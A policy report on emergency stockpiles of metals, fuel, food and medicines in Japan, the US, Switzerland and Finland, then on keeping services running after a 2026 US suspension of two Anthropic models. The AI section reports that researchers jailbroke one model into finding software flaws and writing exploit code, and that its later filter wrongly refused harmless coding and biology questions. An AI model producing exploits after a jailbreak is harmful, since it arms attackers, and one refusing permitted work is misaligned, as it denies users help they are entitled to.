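The Commission modeled its planned center on the Japan Organization for Metals and Energy Security (JOGMEC), a state body. Japan has stored rare metals since 1983, usually aiming for 60 days of domestic use. In 2020 the government raised the target to as much as 180 days for the riskiest materials. JOGMEC holds the national stock, and the economy ministry oversees releases to Japanese industry.

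The United States has long had a government-owned National Defense Stockpile, mainly for military needs. In February 2026 President Trump announced a second reserve, Project Vault, for ordinary manufacturers. The US Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, approved a loan of up to $10 billion for it, and private investors were to add nearly $2 billion. Commodity traders buy the materials. Companies that join pay fees and storage costs and commit in advance to buying the materials they ask the reserve to store.

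| | Japan's reserve | Project Vault, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the material | A state body | An independent public-private venture |
| Who pays | Mainly the government | Member companies and investors, with a federal loan |
| Who can draw on it | Japanese industry, under government rules | Member companies |

Project Vault should cost taxpayers less than a public reserve if its members pay their fees and the loan is repaid. But the stock serves only those who joined. A carmaker can afford the fees, but a small company that makes parts for hospital ventilators may not be able to, and would then have no claim on the metal in a crisis. In Japan, the government could give such a company priority.

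Under the announced plan, members can also take material in normal times if they replace it later. This helps rotate the stock and resembles the loans from the US oil reserve. But if several members draw on the stock as a shortage begins, they may be unable to replace what they took until the shortage ends. A rule suspending ordinary withdrawals at the first sign of a shortage would prevent this.

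The managers of both reserves have to decide what form of material to store. Rare earth oxide keeps well and suits many uses, but it is useless to a country that cannot turn it into metal and magnets. Finished magnets are ready to use, but each motor needs its own size and grade, which makes magnets hard to stockpile for the same reason as chips. A government could store oxide centrally and require motor makers to keep a few months' worth of their own magnets.

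Filling a new reserve is hard when the main supplier is the one the buyer is worried about. The Commission reports that limited export licenses from China are among the reasons European companies hold little stock. Other reasons are a lack of storage and financing, and specifications that change while the material is in the warehouse. Some materials, such as gallium and germanium, have only one or a few sellers, so a large government purchase could raise the price for everyone.

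A processing plant takes more than 180 days to build, so stocks of 60 or 180 days can only cover the time that existing producers elsewhere need to expand. The stocks work only if those producers are still in business.

### Price floors and purchase guarantees

New producers often fail because a dominant supplier can sell for less than it costs them to produce. The Commission estimates that making permanent magnets in the EU can cost three times as much as elsewhere. It accuses China of subsidies, overcapacity and predatory pricing, but also blames Europe's energy prices and stricter rules. Banks are reluctant to finance a plant that a fall in prices could bankrupt.

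A price floor removes much of this risk. The government pays the producer the difference whenever the market price is too low:

*yearly payment = (floor price − market price) × amount sold.*

Suppose a European plant makes 1,000 tonnes of a rare earth metal a year and needs €100 a kilogram to stay open. If the market price is €60, a price floor of €100 costs the government €40 million a year. If the dominant supplier then cuts its price to €40, the government pays €60 million and the plant stays open. A supplier that sells 50,000 tonnes a year would lose €1 billion in annual revenue by making that cut, while the government would pay an extra €20 million. A floor can therefore discourage price wars as well as protect the plant from them. It works less well if the supplier can cut its price only for the new plant's customers, or if the supplier's own government covers its losses.

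Under a contract for difference, the producer also pays the government back when the price is high. At a market price of €130, the plant in the example would owe €30 million. The government recovers some of its money this way, but investors have less to gain from a boom.

With a purchase guarantee, the government or a company promises to buy a set amount at a set price. Buying the plant's whole output would cost the government €100 million. If it then sold the metal at €60 a kilogram, its net cost would be €40 million, the same as with the floor. It could instead keep the metal, so a purchase guarantee is well suited to filling a reserve. Unlike a floor, the guarantee also protects a producer whose customers refuse to switch at any price.

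The United States has used both tools together. In July 2025 the Defense Department promised MP Materials, which runs a rare earth mine in California, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. It also guaranteed that all the magnets from the company's next factory would have buyers for ten years, so the support covers magnet making, which the EU's benchmarks leave out.

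In 2011, after China had restricted rare earth exports, the Japanese state agency JOGMEC and the trading company Sojitz agreed to provide $250 million to the Australian miner Lynas in return for priority supply. After rare earth prices collapsed, the lenders lowered the interest rate and gave Lynas more time to repay. Lynas survived and now meets much of Japan's demand, but Japan still gets most of its rare earths from China.

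The EU is further behind. In RESourceEU, the Commission promised only to study a price floor and to work on contracts for difference with governments and banks. The Commission also runs a platform that matches buyers with sellers, but the platform cannot help much while European materials cost far more than Chinese ones.

Forcing companies to diversify, as the Commission has proposed, would make buyers rather than taxpayers pay the difference. If an electric car contains 2 kilograms of magnets at €50 a kilogram, European magnets at three times the price would add €200 to the cost of the car, less than 1% of a €30,000 price. For all 19,000 tonnes of magnets the EU uses, the extra cost would be €1.9 billion a year. But carmakers could avoid this cost by importing finished motors, and the EU would then lose its motor factories as well. To prevent this, a mandate would have to cover magnets inside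 imported parts.

Long price guarantees also carry risks, because they give producers less reason to cut costs and because customers may stop needing the product. The auditors note that wind turbine makers could switch to designs with few magnets or none. If that happened, a government with a ten-year contract would keep paying for metal that turbine makers no longer needed.

A guarantee also does not ensure that the plant will supply the country that paid for it. The Commission says it will attach strict conditions to EU funding so that projects deliver to their intended markets. The contract should specify who gets the output in a shortage, because the producer will then have much better offers from other buyers.

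## Compulsory stocks held by private firms in Switzerland and Finland

Switzerland requires private companies to hold emergency stocks of food, fuel and medicines, called compulsory stocks, whereas the EU's minerals law doesn't require companies or governments to store anything. About 280 companies held compulsory stocks at the end of 2025, according to *Strategic stockpiling* by the Federal Office for National Economic Supply (FONES, or BWL in German). FONES checks the stocks, but the companies own them and can use and replace the goods in their ordinary business as long as they keep the agreed amount.

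### Who has to store what

The Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on National Economic Supply* (2016) makes private companies responsible for supplying the country, and the state steps in only when they cannot. The government lists the essential goods. Companies that import one of these goods, produce it or sell it for the first time in Switzerland may have to sign a storage contract with the Federal Office for National Economic Supply (FONES). The contract sets the amount, quality and location of the stock. If a company does not sign within a reasonable time, FONES can order it to. The government can also require a permit to import the good. A company may pay someone else to store its share.

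BWL's *Berichterstattung über die Aufsichtstätigkeit und die Garantiefonds der Pflichtlagerorganisationen* (2026), the yearly oversight report, compares the targets with what companies actually held.

| Good | Target, in months of normal use | Stock at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread wheat | 4 | 15% above target |
| Cooking oils and fats | 4 | 6% below |
| Sugar | 3 | On target |
| Coffee | 3 | 8% below |
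| Protein feed for animals | 2 | 1% above |
| Gasoline | 4.5 | 4% above |
| Diesel | 4.5 | 3% above |
| Heating oil | 4.5 | 43% above |
| Jet fuel | 3 | 26% below |
| Vaccines | 4 | 4% below |
| Strong painkillers | 3 | 1% above |

The oversight report gives a target of three months for antibiotics and other drugs against infections in people, while FONES's *Range of compulsory stocks* gives five to six months. Switzerland has no large underground stores for natural gas, so the gas industry pays for extra stocks of heating oil, which dual-fuel boilers can burn instead.

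FONES's head of compulsory stocks told SwissCommunity that choosing which goods to stockpile is "not an exact science." According to Swissinfo's *Why Switzerland stockpiles for possible emergencies*, FONES once decided that coffee was no longer vital, and the government announced that it would end the coffee stocks. The government kept them after a public consultation in 2019.

The amounts are also in dispute. FONES proposed storing enough food to give everyone about 2,300 calories a day until the next harvest, even if all food imports stopped for up to 12 months. *Bericht zur Vorratshaltung 2023* (BWL, 2023) put the grain needed for this at 755,000 tonnes, up from about 508,000. The business federation economiesuisse (2023) objected that imports had never stopped so completely for so long. At the end of 2025 companies still held only about 507,000 tonnes.

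The federation is right that the scenario is extreme. But the whole system of food stocks cost 61.4 million francs in 2025, so even if that cost rose in proportion to the amount of grain stored, the increase would be about 3 francs per resident a year. That is low enough to justify storing more grain even if the disaster is unlikely.

economiesuisse also wanted to replace the fixed amount with a minimum and a yearly average, so that companies would not have to store the full amount at harvest time. This would make rotation easier. The country could count only on the minimum, however, because a crisis might begin when stocks were at their lowest.

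### Loans, funds and the cost per resident

A company that has to store months of diesel ties up a lot of money. The Swiss federal government guarantees bank loans for the stock, which lowers the interest rate, and lets companies write off part of the stock's value against tax. If a company with a guaranteed loan goes bankrupt and the government takes over the debt, the government also takes ownership of the goods, ahead of other creditors.

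The guarantees are now a small part of the system. At the end of 2025 they covered 132 million francs of loans to 34 companies, about 5% of the stocks' total value of 2.6 billion francs. Most of the support comes from guarantee funds, which each industry runs through its own organization. According to FONES's *Funding of compulsory stocks*, the funds pay for warehouse rent, capital, insurance and handling. They also lend stockholders money to protect them against falling prices. Importers, and domestic producers in some industries, pay a contribution on each unit they sell and pass it on to customers through higher prices. For medicines, the companies licensed to sell them bear the cost.

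Switzerland's compulsory stocks cost 137.2 million francs in 2025, or about 15 francs per resident. Oil and food accounted for nearly 90% of this, and medicines for only 2.3 million francs, about a quarter of a franc per resident. The cost per resident was 43 francs in 1995, and it fell mainly because Switzerland reduced its stocks of oil and food, which also left it with less protection.

### Releases up to the autumn of 2026

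The Delegate for National Economic Supply can release up to 20% of the stock of any product. Releasing more requires an ordinance from the economy minister, which can open the entire stock. For diesel, 20% of the stock covers about 27 days of normal use, or 108 days if a quarter of the supply is missing, so a quick decision by the Delegate is enough for most transport problems.

Companies have often drawn on the medicine stocks. BWL counted 416 such cases from 2019 to 2022, many involving antibiotics, and reported that hospitals always had enough. In the summer and autumn of 2022, BWL released about 455,000 cubic meters of fuel because of low water on the Rhine, rail problems and French strikes.

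The autumn of 2026 was harder. Drought had left the Rhine so low that only a few ships were still carrying fuel, with loads of 300 to 400 tonnes, while the war with Iran had strained the oil market. The government responded with a series of releases:

- **September 1:** up to 20% of the protein feed, almost 16,000 tonnes, until the end of February 2027. BWL's *Versorgungslage* (2026) calls the withdrawals the first ever from the food and feed stocks. The government had also permitted them in 2018, but the Rhine recovered before anyone needed the feed.
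- **October 15:** 30,000 cubic meters of jet fuel for Zurich airport, where Swissinfo's *Switzerland releases fuel reserves to ease shortage risks at Zurich airport* (2026) reported rail delays.
- **October 23:** diesel, after heavy rain in France had delayed pipeline deliveries, according to Urech (2026), in *Schweiz zapft Diesel-Pflichtlager an*.
- **November 3:** up to 50,000 cubic meters more jet fuel for Zurich and Geneva, according to Südostschweiz's *Pflichtlager sichern erneut Flugpetrol-Versorgung an Flughäfen* (2026).
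- **November 30:** jet fuel beyond the Delegate's limit, under a ministerial ordinance.

About 18% of Switzerland's jet fuel stock went to the market in the 46 days to November 29, according to Südostschweiz's *Schweiz zapft wegen Lieferengpässen weiter Flugpetrol-Reserven an*. In the spring, the stock covered 72 days of normal use. If it was still close to that level when the releases began, the 18% equalled about 13 days of use, and the reserve was providing more than a quarter of the country's jet fuel. At that rate, the rest would last another seven months.

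The stock releases mainly responded to problems of transport and refining. BWL noted that protein feed was plentiful on the world market but difficult to get to Switzerland. The releases therefore show that the system works when suppliers still want to sell, but they give less evidence about how it would work if suppliers refused to.

### Rotation and inspection

A grain mill that holds a compulsory stock of wheat grinds the old wheat into flour and restocks with new wheat, so it does not need a separate program to replace expired goods. The bakers who buy its flour will complain if it is bad. The staff and trucks that serve customers every day can also deliver the reserve.

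Rotating stock saves a lot of money on medicines. The Swiss medicine stocks were worth 51 million francs at the end of 2022. If they had a five-year shelf life and companies didn't rotate them, replacing them would cost about 10 million francs a year, over four times what the medicine fund and its administration cost in 2025. The fund may not cover all of the companies' expenses, but the difference is still substantial.

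Stock rotation failed for grass and clover seed, and Switzerland gave up these stocks in the 1990s. The rules were too rigid about which species companies had to store, and so little of the seed was sold each year that losses were high. For goods with few buyers or sellers, FONES now signs voluntary contracts with individual companies. The stocks held under these contracts include uranium fuel rods and enough plastic to make 2.5 million bottles for disinfectant.

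Switzerland opened its ethanol market in 2019, and a year later the market could not meet the demand for disinfectant. One company dominates the trade, so a general duty to hold stocks would have created a lot of paperwork for little benefit. Instead, the government pays directly for the storage of 6,000 tonnes.

### Finland's agency and its committees

Finland relies more on the state. Its National Emergency Supply Agency, founded in 1993, owns large stocks of fuel, grain and medical supplies. The money comes from a levy on electricity and fuels, which goes into a fund outside the state budget. In the early 2020s the levy raised roughly €40 million a year, or €7 to €8 per resident, and added 0.68 cents to the price of a liter of gasoline. This figure leaves out much of what Finnish companies spend on their own stocks, so the Swiss system is not necessarily twice as expensive.

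A 1994 Finnish law requires oil importers to store two months' worth of their imports and sets the requirement for coal at three months. State-owned fuel is meant to bring the total to about five months of normal use. A 2008 law requires drug manufacturers, importers and hospitals to hold three, six or ten months' worth of listed medicines, depending on the drug. A company that runs short can ask the medicines regulator for permission to go below its required level.

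Finland also has committees, known as pools, for industries such as food, oil, water and health care. Companies and officials use them to work out what each industry depends on, write plans and rehearse. In a series of exercises called TIETO, for example, they practice responding to a cyberattack that hits several companies at once. In such a rehearsal, two competitors can learn that they rely on the same trucking company in an emergency, which neither could learn by checking its own stock. But companies may not want to admit their problems in front of competitors.

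Switzerland has a similar arrangement, in which specialists from companies and government prepare the measures together and set the limits on withdrawals.

In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency began releasing masks from Finland's stock of protective equipment to hospitals, while many other countries were still looking for masks. The stock gave Finland time, but the agency had no reliable supplier ready to replace what it released. The first large shipment from China, in April, turned out to be unsuitable for hospital use, and the agency's director resigned over the purchase.

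### Free riders and stocks on paper

A company that avoids the duty to hold stocks can undercut competitors that comply. Swiss law deals with this by requiring more companies to pay into the fund than to hold stocks. FONES can excuse a small importer from holding goods, but the importer still has to pay.

A trader could also cheat by counting the same tank of diesel as both its compulsory stock and the fuel it has promised to customers. In 2025 the industry organizations carried out 806 inspections and FONES another 26, and they found 19 violations, or about one for every 44 inspections. The organizations have a conflict of interest because they represent the companies they inspect, but FONES reviews their records and decides on the penalties. If a company with a federally guaranteed loan holds less compulsory stock than it should, its other goods of the same type count as part of that stock.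 This protects the government as a creditor but does not increase the total supply.

The law itself has allowed the larger gaps. Swissinfo's *Swiss aviation fuel reserves below mandatory levels* reports that Switzerland had 72 days' worth of jet fuel instead of 90 in the spring of 2026, when the Strait of Hormuz was nearly closed. The target is based on average sales over three earlier years, and sales had risen sharply after the pandemic. New importers also normally get three years to build up their share. A grace period is reasonable in calm times, but it makes the stock lag behind in a growing market, where the country needs it most. The measured stock is therefore a better basis for planning than the legally required amount.

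The company that stops deliveries may also own the reserve, as with vendor-managed stocks in the United States. Swiss law addresses this risk by allowing the government, in a severe shortage, to control prices, restrict exports and oblige companies to supply essential goods. The government can enforce such an order because the goods are inside the country.

### What a stock does to the neighbors

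Released Swiss fuel can leave the country because it is sold through normal commercial channels. FONES's head of energy acknowledged in Swissinfo's *Why Switzerland's fuel stockpiles are for Swiss use only* that a foreign trader could buy it and sell it across the border. The ordinance of November 2026 requires companies to offer the released jet fuel on the Swiss market, but this alone does not stop foreign buyers from purchasing it. An export restriction would stop them, at the expense of Switzerland's neighbors. EU countries are legally required to help each other in a fuel shortage, but Switzerland is outside that arrangement except for a gas agreement with Germany and Italy.

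Since 2023 Germany has required makers of many discounted generic drugs to keep about six months' supply, and France can require up to four months' supply of important medicines. Smaller EU countries and drug companies have argued that such rules worsen shortages elsewhere, because filling a stock takes medicines away from others.

Building a national stockpile can reduce supplies to other countries if factories cannot make more. Suppose, as an invented example, that factories make 100 packs of an antibiotic a month for all of Europe, and one large country uses 20 of them. If it builds a six-month stock within a year, it needs 120 extra packs, or 10 a month, which leaves the other countries with 70 packs a month instead of 80. Spreading the purchases over four years would cut their loss from 10 packs a month to 2.5. Once the stock is full, the large country needs only its usual 20 packs a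 month, and the other countries get 80 again, unless old packs expire unsold and have to be replaced.

The size of the country therefore matters more than the number of months. Finland's ten-month rule is stricter than Germany's six-month rule, but if both countries use a drug at the same rate per person, Germany's stock requires about nine times as many packs. The complaint is strongest for drugs that are already scarce and for large stocks that companies must build quickly. It is weaker for drugs whose makers can expand production, because a stock rule then gives them more orders.

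EU policy has moved toward coordinating national stocks without banning them. In its March 2025 proposal for a Critical Medicines Act, the European Commission said that one country's supply measures should not harm other member states, and that stock requirements for companies should be proportionate and transparent and respect solidarity between countries. Its July 2025 stockpiling strategy added a network for governments to share information and coordinate their reserves. In January 2026 the European Parliament called for a system that could move medicines from one country's stock to another's as a last resort.

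The principle in the Commission's proposal is sound but would be hard to enforce, because a pharmacy in Latvia that runs out of an antibiotic can rarely prove that stock held in Germany caused the shortage. Moving stock between countries would help more directly, although a government that expects to lose its reserve in a crisis has less reason to pay for one. Packs printed in one country's language may also be unsuitable for patients in another.

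Switzerland used a simpler remedy when immunoglobulins, antibodies made from donated blood plasma, were persistently scarce. It suspended the duty to store the most common type for a year, until the end of 2025. The stock had fallen to 58 kilograms against a target of 375, and forcing companies to refill it would have taken scarce medicine from patients. A large country could write such a suspension into its rules in advance, with a slow schedule for refilling, but it would then enter the next crisis with less in storage.

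## The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic turned off its two newest models, and every customer using them lost access immediately. A Swiss importer whose supplier stops shipping diesel still has months' worth in its own tanks. Most companies that use an AI model over the internet have no such stock, because the model runs on someone else's computers and produces each answer only when a user asks for it.

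### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against requests to do this. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

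At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not bar. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed in service.

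*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the directive was a Commerce Department letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to a foreign person. The United States had used export controls on chips for years but had never enforced them against access to a running model. Customers had no warning and usually no remedy under their contracts.

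On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait a little longer.

Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique behind the order more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless coding requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that Fable 5 now also refused basic biology questions.

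### The dispute over the order

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile actors could use such a method to reach the model's full abilities.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing unusual. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that applying the standard used for the suspension to every developer would essentially halt the release of new models.

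Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, though it also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Some observers saw the order as punishment. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

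For foreign customers, this was more like an embargo than a supplier's refusal, because Anthropic wanted to serve them but the law forbade it. No AI system had any part in the decision. Offering Anthropic better terms would not have helped, so the European Union took its case to the White House, according to The Next Web (2026).

### What customers lost

Many customers could replace the models almost at once. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, by the software company Cosmic, describes AI agents that switched automatically to Opus 4.8 and stayed there after July 1 unless someone switched them back. Under the bridging rule, these customers need no stock because their replacement time is close to zero.

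Switching was harder for companies that did not know where they were using the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to check for them in their sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows, some of which adopted the latest model automatically. Clients also had to consider whether their data rules, promises to customers or industry regulations required a review before they used a substitute. A hospital might therefore have to approve another model before using it, even if that model was already on sale.

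The research firm Gartner recommended that companies choose their own substitutes instead of accepting the vendor's default, and pause any work that could not tolerate a weaker or different model. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, Gartner warned that people might have to take back work that depended entirely on the newest model's abilities.

There is little evidence of serious damage. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses stopped mid-task because they had built the models into their operations, but name no company and give no figure for the losses. Gartner judged the immediate effect limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. It was also expensive, and Gizmodo reported in August that most companies could do their everyday work with cheaper models.

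Security teams may have lost more. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to an earlier version of Mythos. The first group to get Mythos 5 back was entirely American. If a foreign bank or utility found a dangerous flaw two weeks late as a result, the harm would be hard to trace.

The suspension was a mild test because it lasted 19 days, affected models that few services had had time to depend on, and left good substitutes available. The damage would probably have been much greater if the government had shut down all of Anthropic's models, or had suspended Fable 5 after hospitals had used it for two years.

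### Contracts with several providers

The simplest protection is a second supplier. Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Reuters in June that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models (Marchandon, *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). Foreign banks also began to look for more providers (*Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*).

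A second American provider gives limited protection against a US government order. In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Suppose each of two providers has a 5% chance of a long outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.25%. But if there is also a 2% chance that one government stops both, the risk of losing both is at least 2%.

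Chinese models have become a common alternative. On OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers, American models fell from roughly 70% of traffic to about 30% in the year to August 2026, while Chinese models passed 60%, according to Fortune (2026). Price is a better explanation for this shift than the suspension. A million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The suspension cannot explain much of the shift, because Chinese models already held the top four places in the week before Gordon wrote about it.

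A contract can also set aside money in advance for switching to another system. In Policy Options (2026), the Canadian writer Bruce Tong proposed a "portability reserve," a share of each critical public AI contract that would pay for migration tools, alternative vendors and fallback capacity. Agencies could still buy the best system, but would also have to fund a way to leave it. This should work better than a right to compensation, which would not keep a hospital's systems running.

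### Open-weight models in storage

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a developer publishes them, the model is called "open-weight", and anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Neither the developer nor a foreign government can then switch that copy off. Orange compared using a Chinese model this way to buying a painting in China and bringing it home.

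The file costs little to keep and does not run down with use, so it has no days of cover. To run the model in an emergency, however, its owner also needs:

- enough chips to hold the model and serve users at the busiest hour;
- electricity and cooling for the chips;
- staff who can install the model and keep it running;
- software that connects the model to the owner's records and tools, tested with that particular model.

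The number of chips has to satisfy two conditions:

*chips needed = the larger of (model size ÷ memory per chip) and (peak demand ÷ output per chip).*

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, so a computer needs at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to load the model, and some additional memory to run it. If a hospital group needs 10,000 tokens a second at its busiest hour and each chip can produce 250, it needs 40 chips. With 16, it could run the model but would meet 40% of peak demand. The number of chips limits how much a stored model can be used, just as pumps and pipelines limit how fast oil can be drawn from a reserve.

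If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, the 40 chips need 60 kilowatts, about as much as 50 American homes. A large hospital could probably supply that from its own generators. A reserve for a whole country would be harder to power, and Tong considers electricity the main limit on Canada's plans, because the provinces control the power systems.

A stored model file without the chips or trained operators to run it is a form of cold standby. A hospital that ordered chips only after a cutoff would compete for them with everyone else who had lost the same model. If the hospital already uses the stored model for some routine work, it has warm standby and could move urgent tasks to that model within hours or days.

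### How far stored models lag

At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones. According to Gordon, DeepSeek had estimated that its V4 model trailed by three to six months. The gap was large on cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests of Kimi K3 that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published in July.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
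|---|---|---|
| Exploits that gained the most serious kind of control, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer of a closed model would get less help with such tasks, so the practical gap is smaller than the one in the table.

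A stored copy falls further behind the best closed models until its owner replaces it. If new open-weight models trail the best closed ones by five months and a hospital updates its copy once a year, its fallback will be between 5 and 17 months behind. That lag is probably acceptable for summarizing patient records, but it is more worrying for defending the hospital's network, since attackers may be using newer models. Storage is inexpensive, so the main expense of updating the copy is testing each new model with the hospital's software.

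The Centre for Future Generations warns that relying uncritically on Chinese open-weight models swaps one dependency for another. China could restrict future releases, but copies people had already downloaded would keep working. Users would gradually fall behind rather than lose service overnight, so they would have months or years to find another source.

### Reserved computing power

Several proposals compare computing power to the US oil reserve. On May 26, more than two weeks before the suspension, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the leaders of Congress about "strategic compute," a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and operators for government use. Lehane (2026) pointed out that new models arrive within months, while new computing capacity takes much longer to build. OpenAI would benefit from such a reserve because the government could run OpenAI's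 models on it, but his point about timing is sound.

Unlike oil, computing power cannot be stored. A chip that sits idle today cannot do twice as much work tomorrow, so a compute reserve is standby capacity. The chips also age quickly, so their owner has to keep replacing them, as with a stock of medicines. A government could save much of this cost by letting ordinary customers use the chips until it needed them, as the European Union does with its reserved vaccine plants.

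Demand in an emergency may also be far above normal. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), an American group that wants a compute reserve for the military, says that daily token use rose by 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level, during the first 38 days of the US campaign against Iran. A reserve sized for ordinary use would have covered about 2% of that demand.

In Australia, The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) proposed that foreign technology companies set aside a guaranteed share of the data centers they build there. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warned that hosting American services on French soil would not stop Washington from having them switched off. The Australian plan partly addresses this risk by adding a national model for sensitive government work. But an American data center owner might still have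 to obey American orders, so the government would also need its own staff to be able to run the reserved machines.

### National models

Building a national model is the most expensive of these proposals. The cost of training the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for them, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A country that could match the leaders for $1 billion today would need $4 billion to $12 billion two years later. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht criticizes Europe for announcing such ambitions without the money to achieve them, though he thinks middle powers may eventually have no other choice.

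A model that only has to keep essential services running can be much less advanced. France's Mistral supplies its armed forces with models that run on French-controlled infrastructure. The Canadian company Cohere sells models that customers can run on machines with no internet connection. Its chief executive told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that Cohere therefore cannot revoke the service. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the design does prevent a remote shutdown. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that even a minimal fallback would make the loss of a foreign system bearable and so weaken the supplier's threat to withdraw it.

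Many national AI projects already build on models developed by others. An index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China lists 50 language models. Of the 40 projects that disclosed how they built their models, 23 used existing open weights for at least some of them (consensusdrift, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*). *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial products sold as "sovereign" also tend to rely on foreign technology.

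This matters less for a fallback than for national pride. A hospital can keep using a foreign open-weight model after its developer stops cooperating, if the hospital has the model file, the machines and people who can run them. A country that wants protection within a year should therefore start by testing existing open-weight models on domestic machines. Training its own model becomes more valuable if foreign developers stop publishing their weights, but by then the country would need researchers and computing capacity that take years to build up.

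## Keeping services running without AI

A hospital or bank that loses an AI model and cannot switch to another has to give the work back to its trained staff, who become its standby capacity. Like staff at the idle vaccine plants in Baltimore and Texas, they may be out of practice when the emergency comes, and there may be too few of them.

### Continuity rules for banks

Banks already face detailed rules about surviving the loss of a system. In the United Kingdom, a bank must identify its important business services, such as payments, and set an "impact tolerance" for each one, which is the longest or most extensive disruption it considers tolerable. It must then map the people, systems and suppliers behind each service and show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, explains that these rules took full effect in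 2025 and cover AI like any other technology.

The time needed to activate a fallback has to be shorter than the disruption a service can tolerate. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen payments for fraud and sets a tolerance of 24 hours for disruption to payments. If its staff need two days to take over the screening, payments will stop for too long, however detailed the bank's plan is.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to write and test continuity plans for their computer systems and to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. An exit plan works best when the supplier gives notice, which Anthropic's customers did not get in June 2026.

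UK banks set their own tolerances for disruption and choose many of the scenarios they test. A bank that considers a refusal by its AI supplier implausible may therefore never test for one.

Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, sees another weakness in tolerances that only count hours of downtime. An AI system can keep answering while its answers get worse. In his example, a bank starts lending to a new group of customers, and its credit model still scores every application on time but makes more and more errors. Accuracy can also fall if the supplier changes the underlying model. He wants banks to decide in advance how inaccurate a system can become before they treat it as having failed.

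### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby sorts AI dependencies by what the firm could do if the AI stopped.

| Type of dependency | What the firm can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutable | Switch to another model or provider in an acceptable time | A writing tool that works with several models |
| Degradable | Continue at a lower level with staff or simpler software | A customer service chatbot backed by a staffed contact center |
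| Irreducible | Nothing, so the service stops too | A payment monitoring model whose predecessor the bank has scrapped |

A dependency's type can change without anyone deciding that it should. In Shelby's contact center example, an AI assistant answers customers' first questions, and the bank keeps enough human agents to take over, so the dependency is degradable. But because the assistant works well, the bank is tempted to save money by cutting agents. If it cuts too many, the dependency becomes irreducible, even though the bank's risk register still lists the contact center as the fallback.

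Shelby's rule is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control." People count as a fallback only if the firm employs enough of them, they can still do the work without AI, and they practice often enough to keep that skill. This is much stricter than the usual promise of human oversight, and it is the right standard because a contact center that loses its AI can't answer calls without staff.

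The same staff can also appear in several plans. A bank might use one AI provider for its chatbot, document checks and office software, and expect the same 50 people to cover for each. If the provider stops serving the bank, all three services will need those people on the same day. For this reason, Shelby recommends assessing the loss of a provider as a whole.

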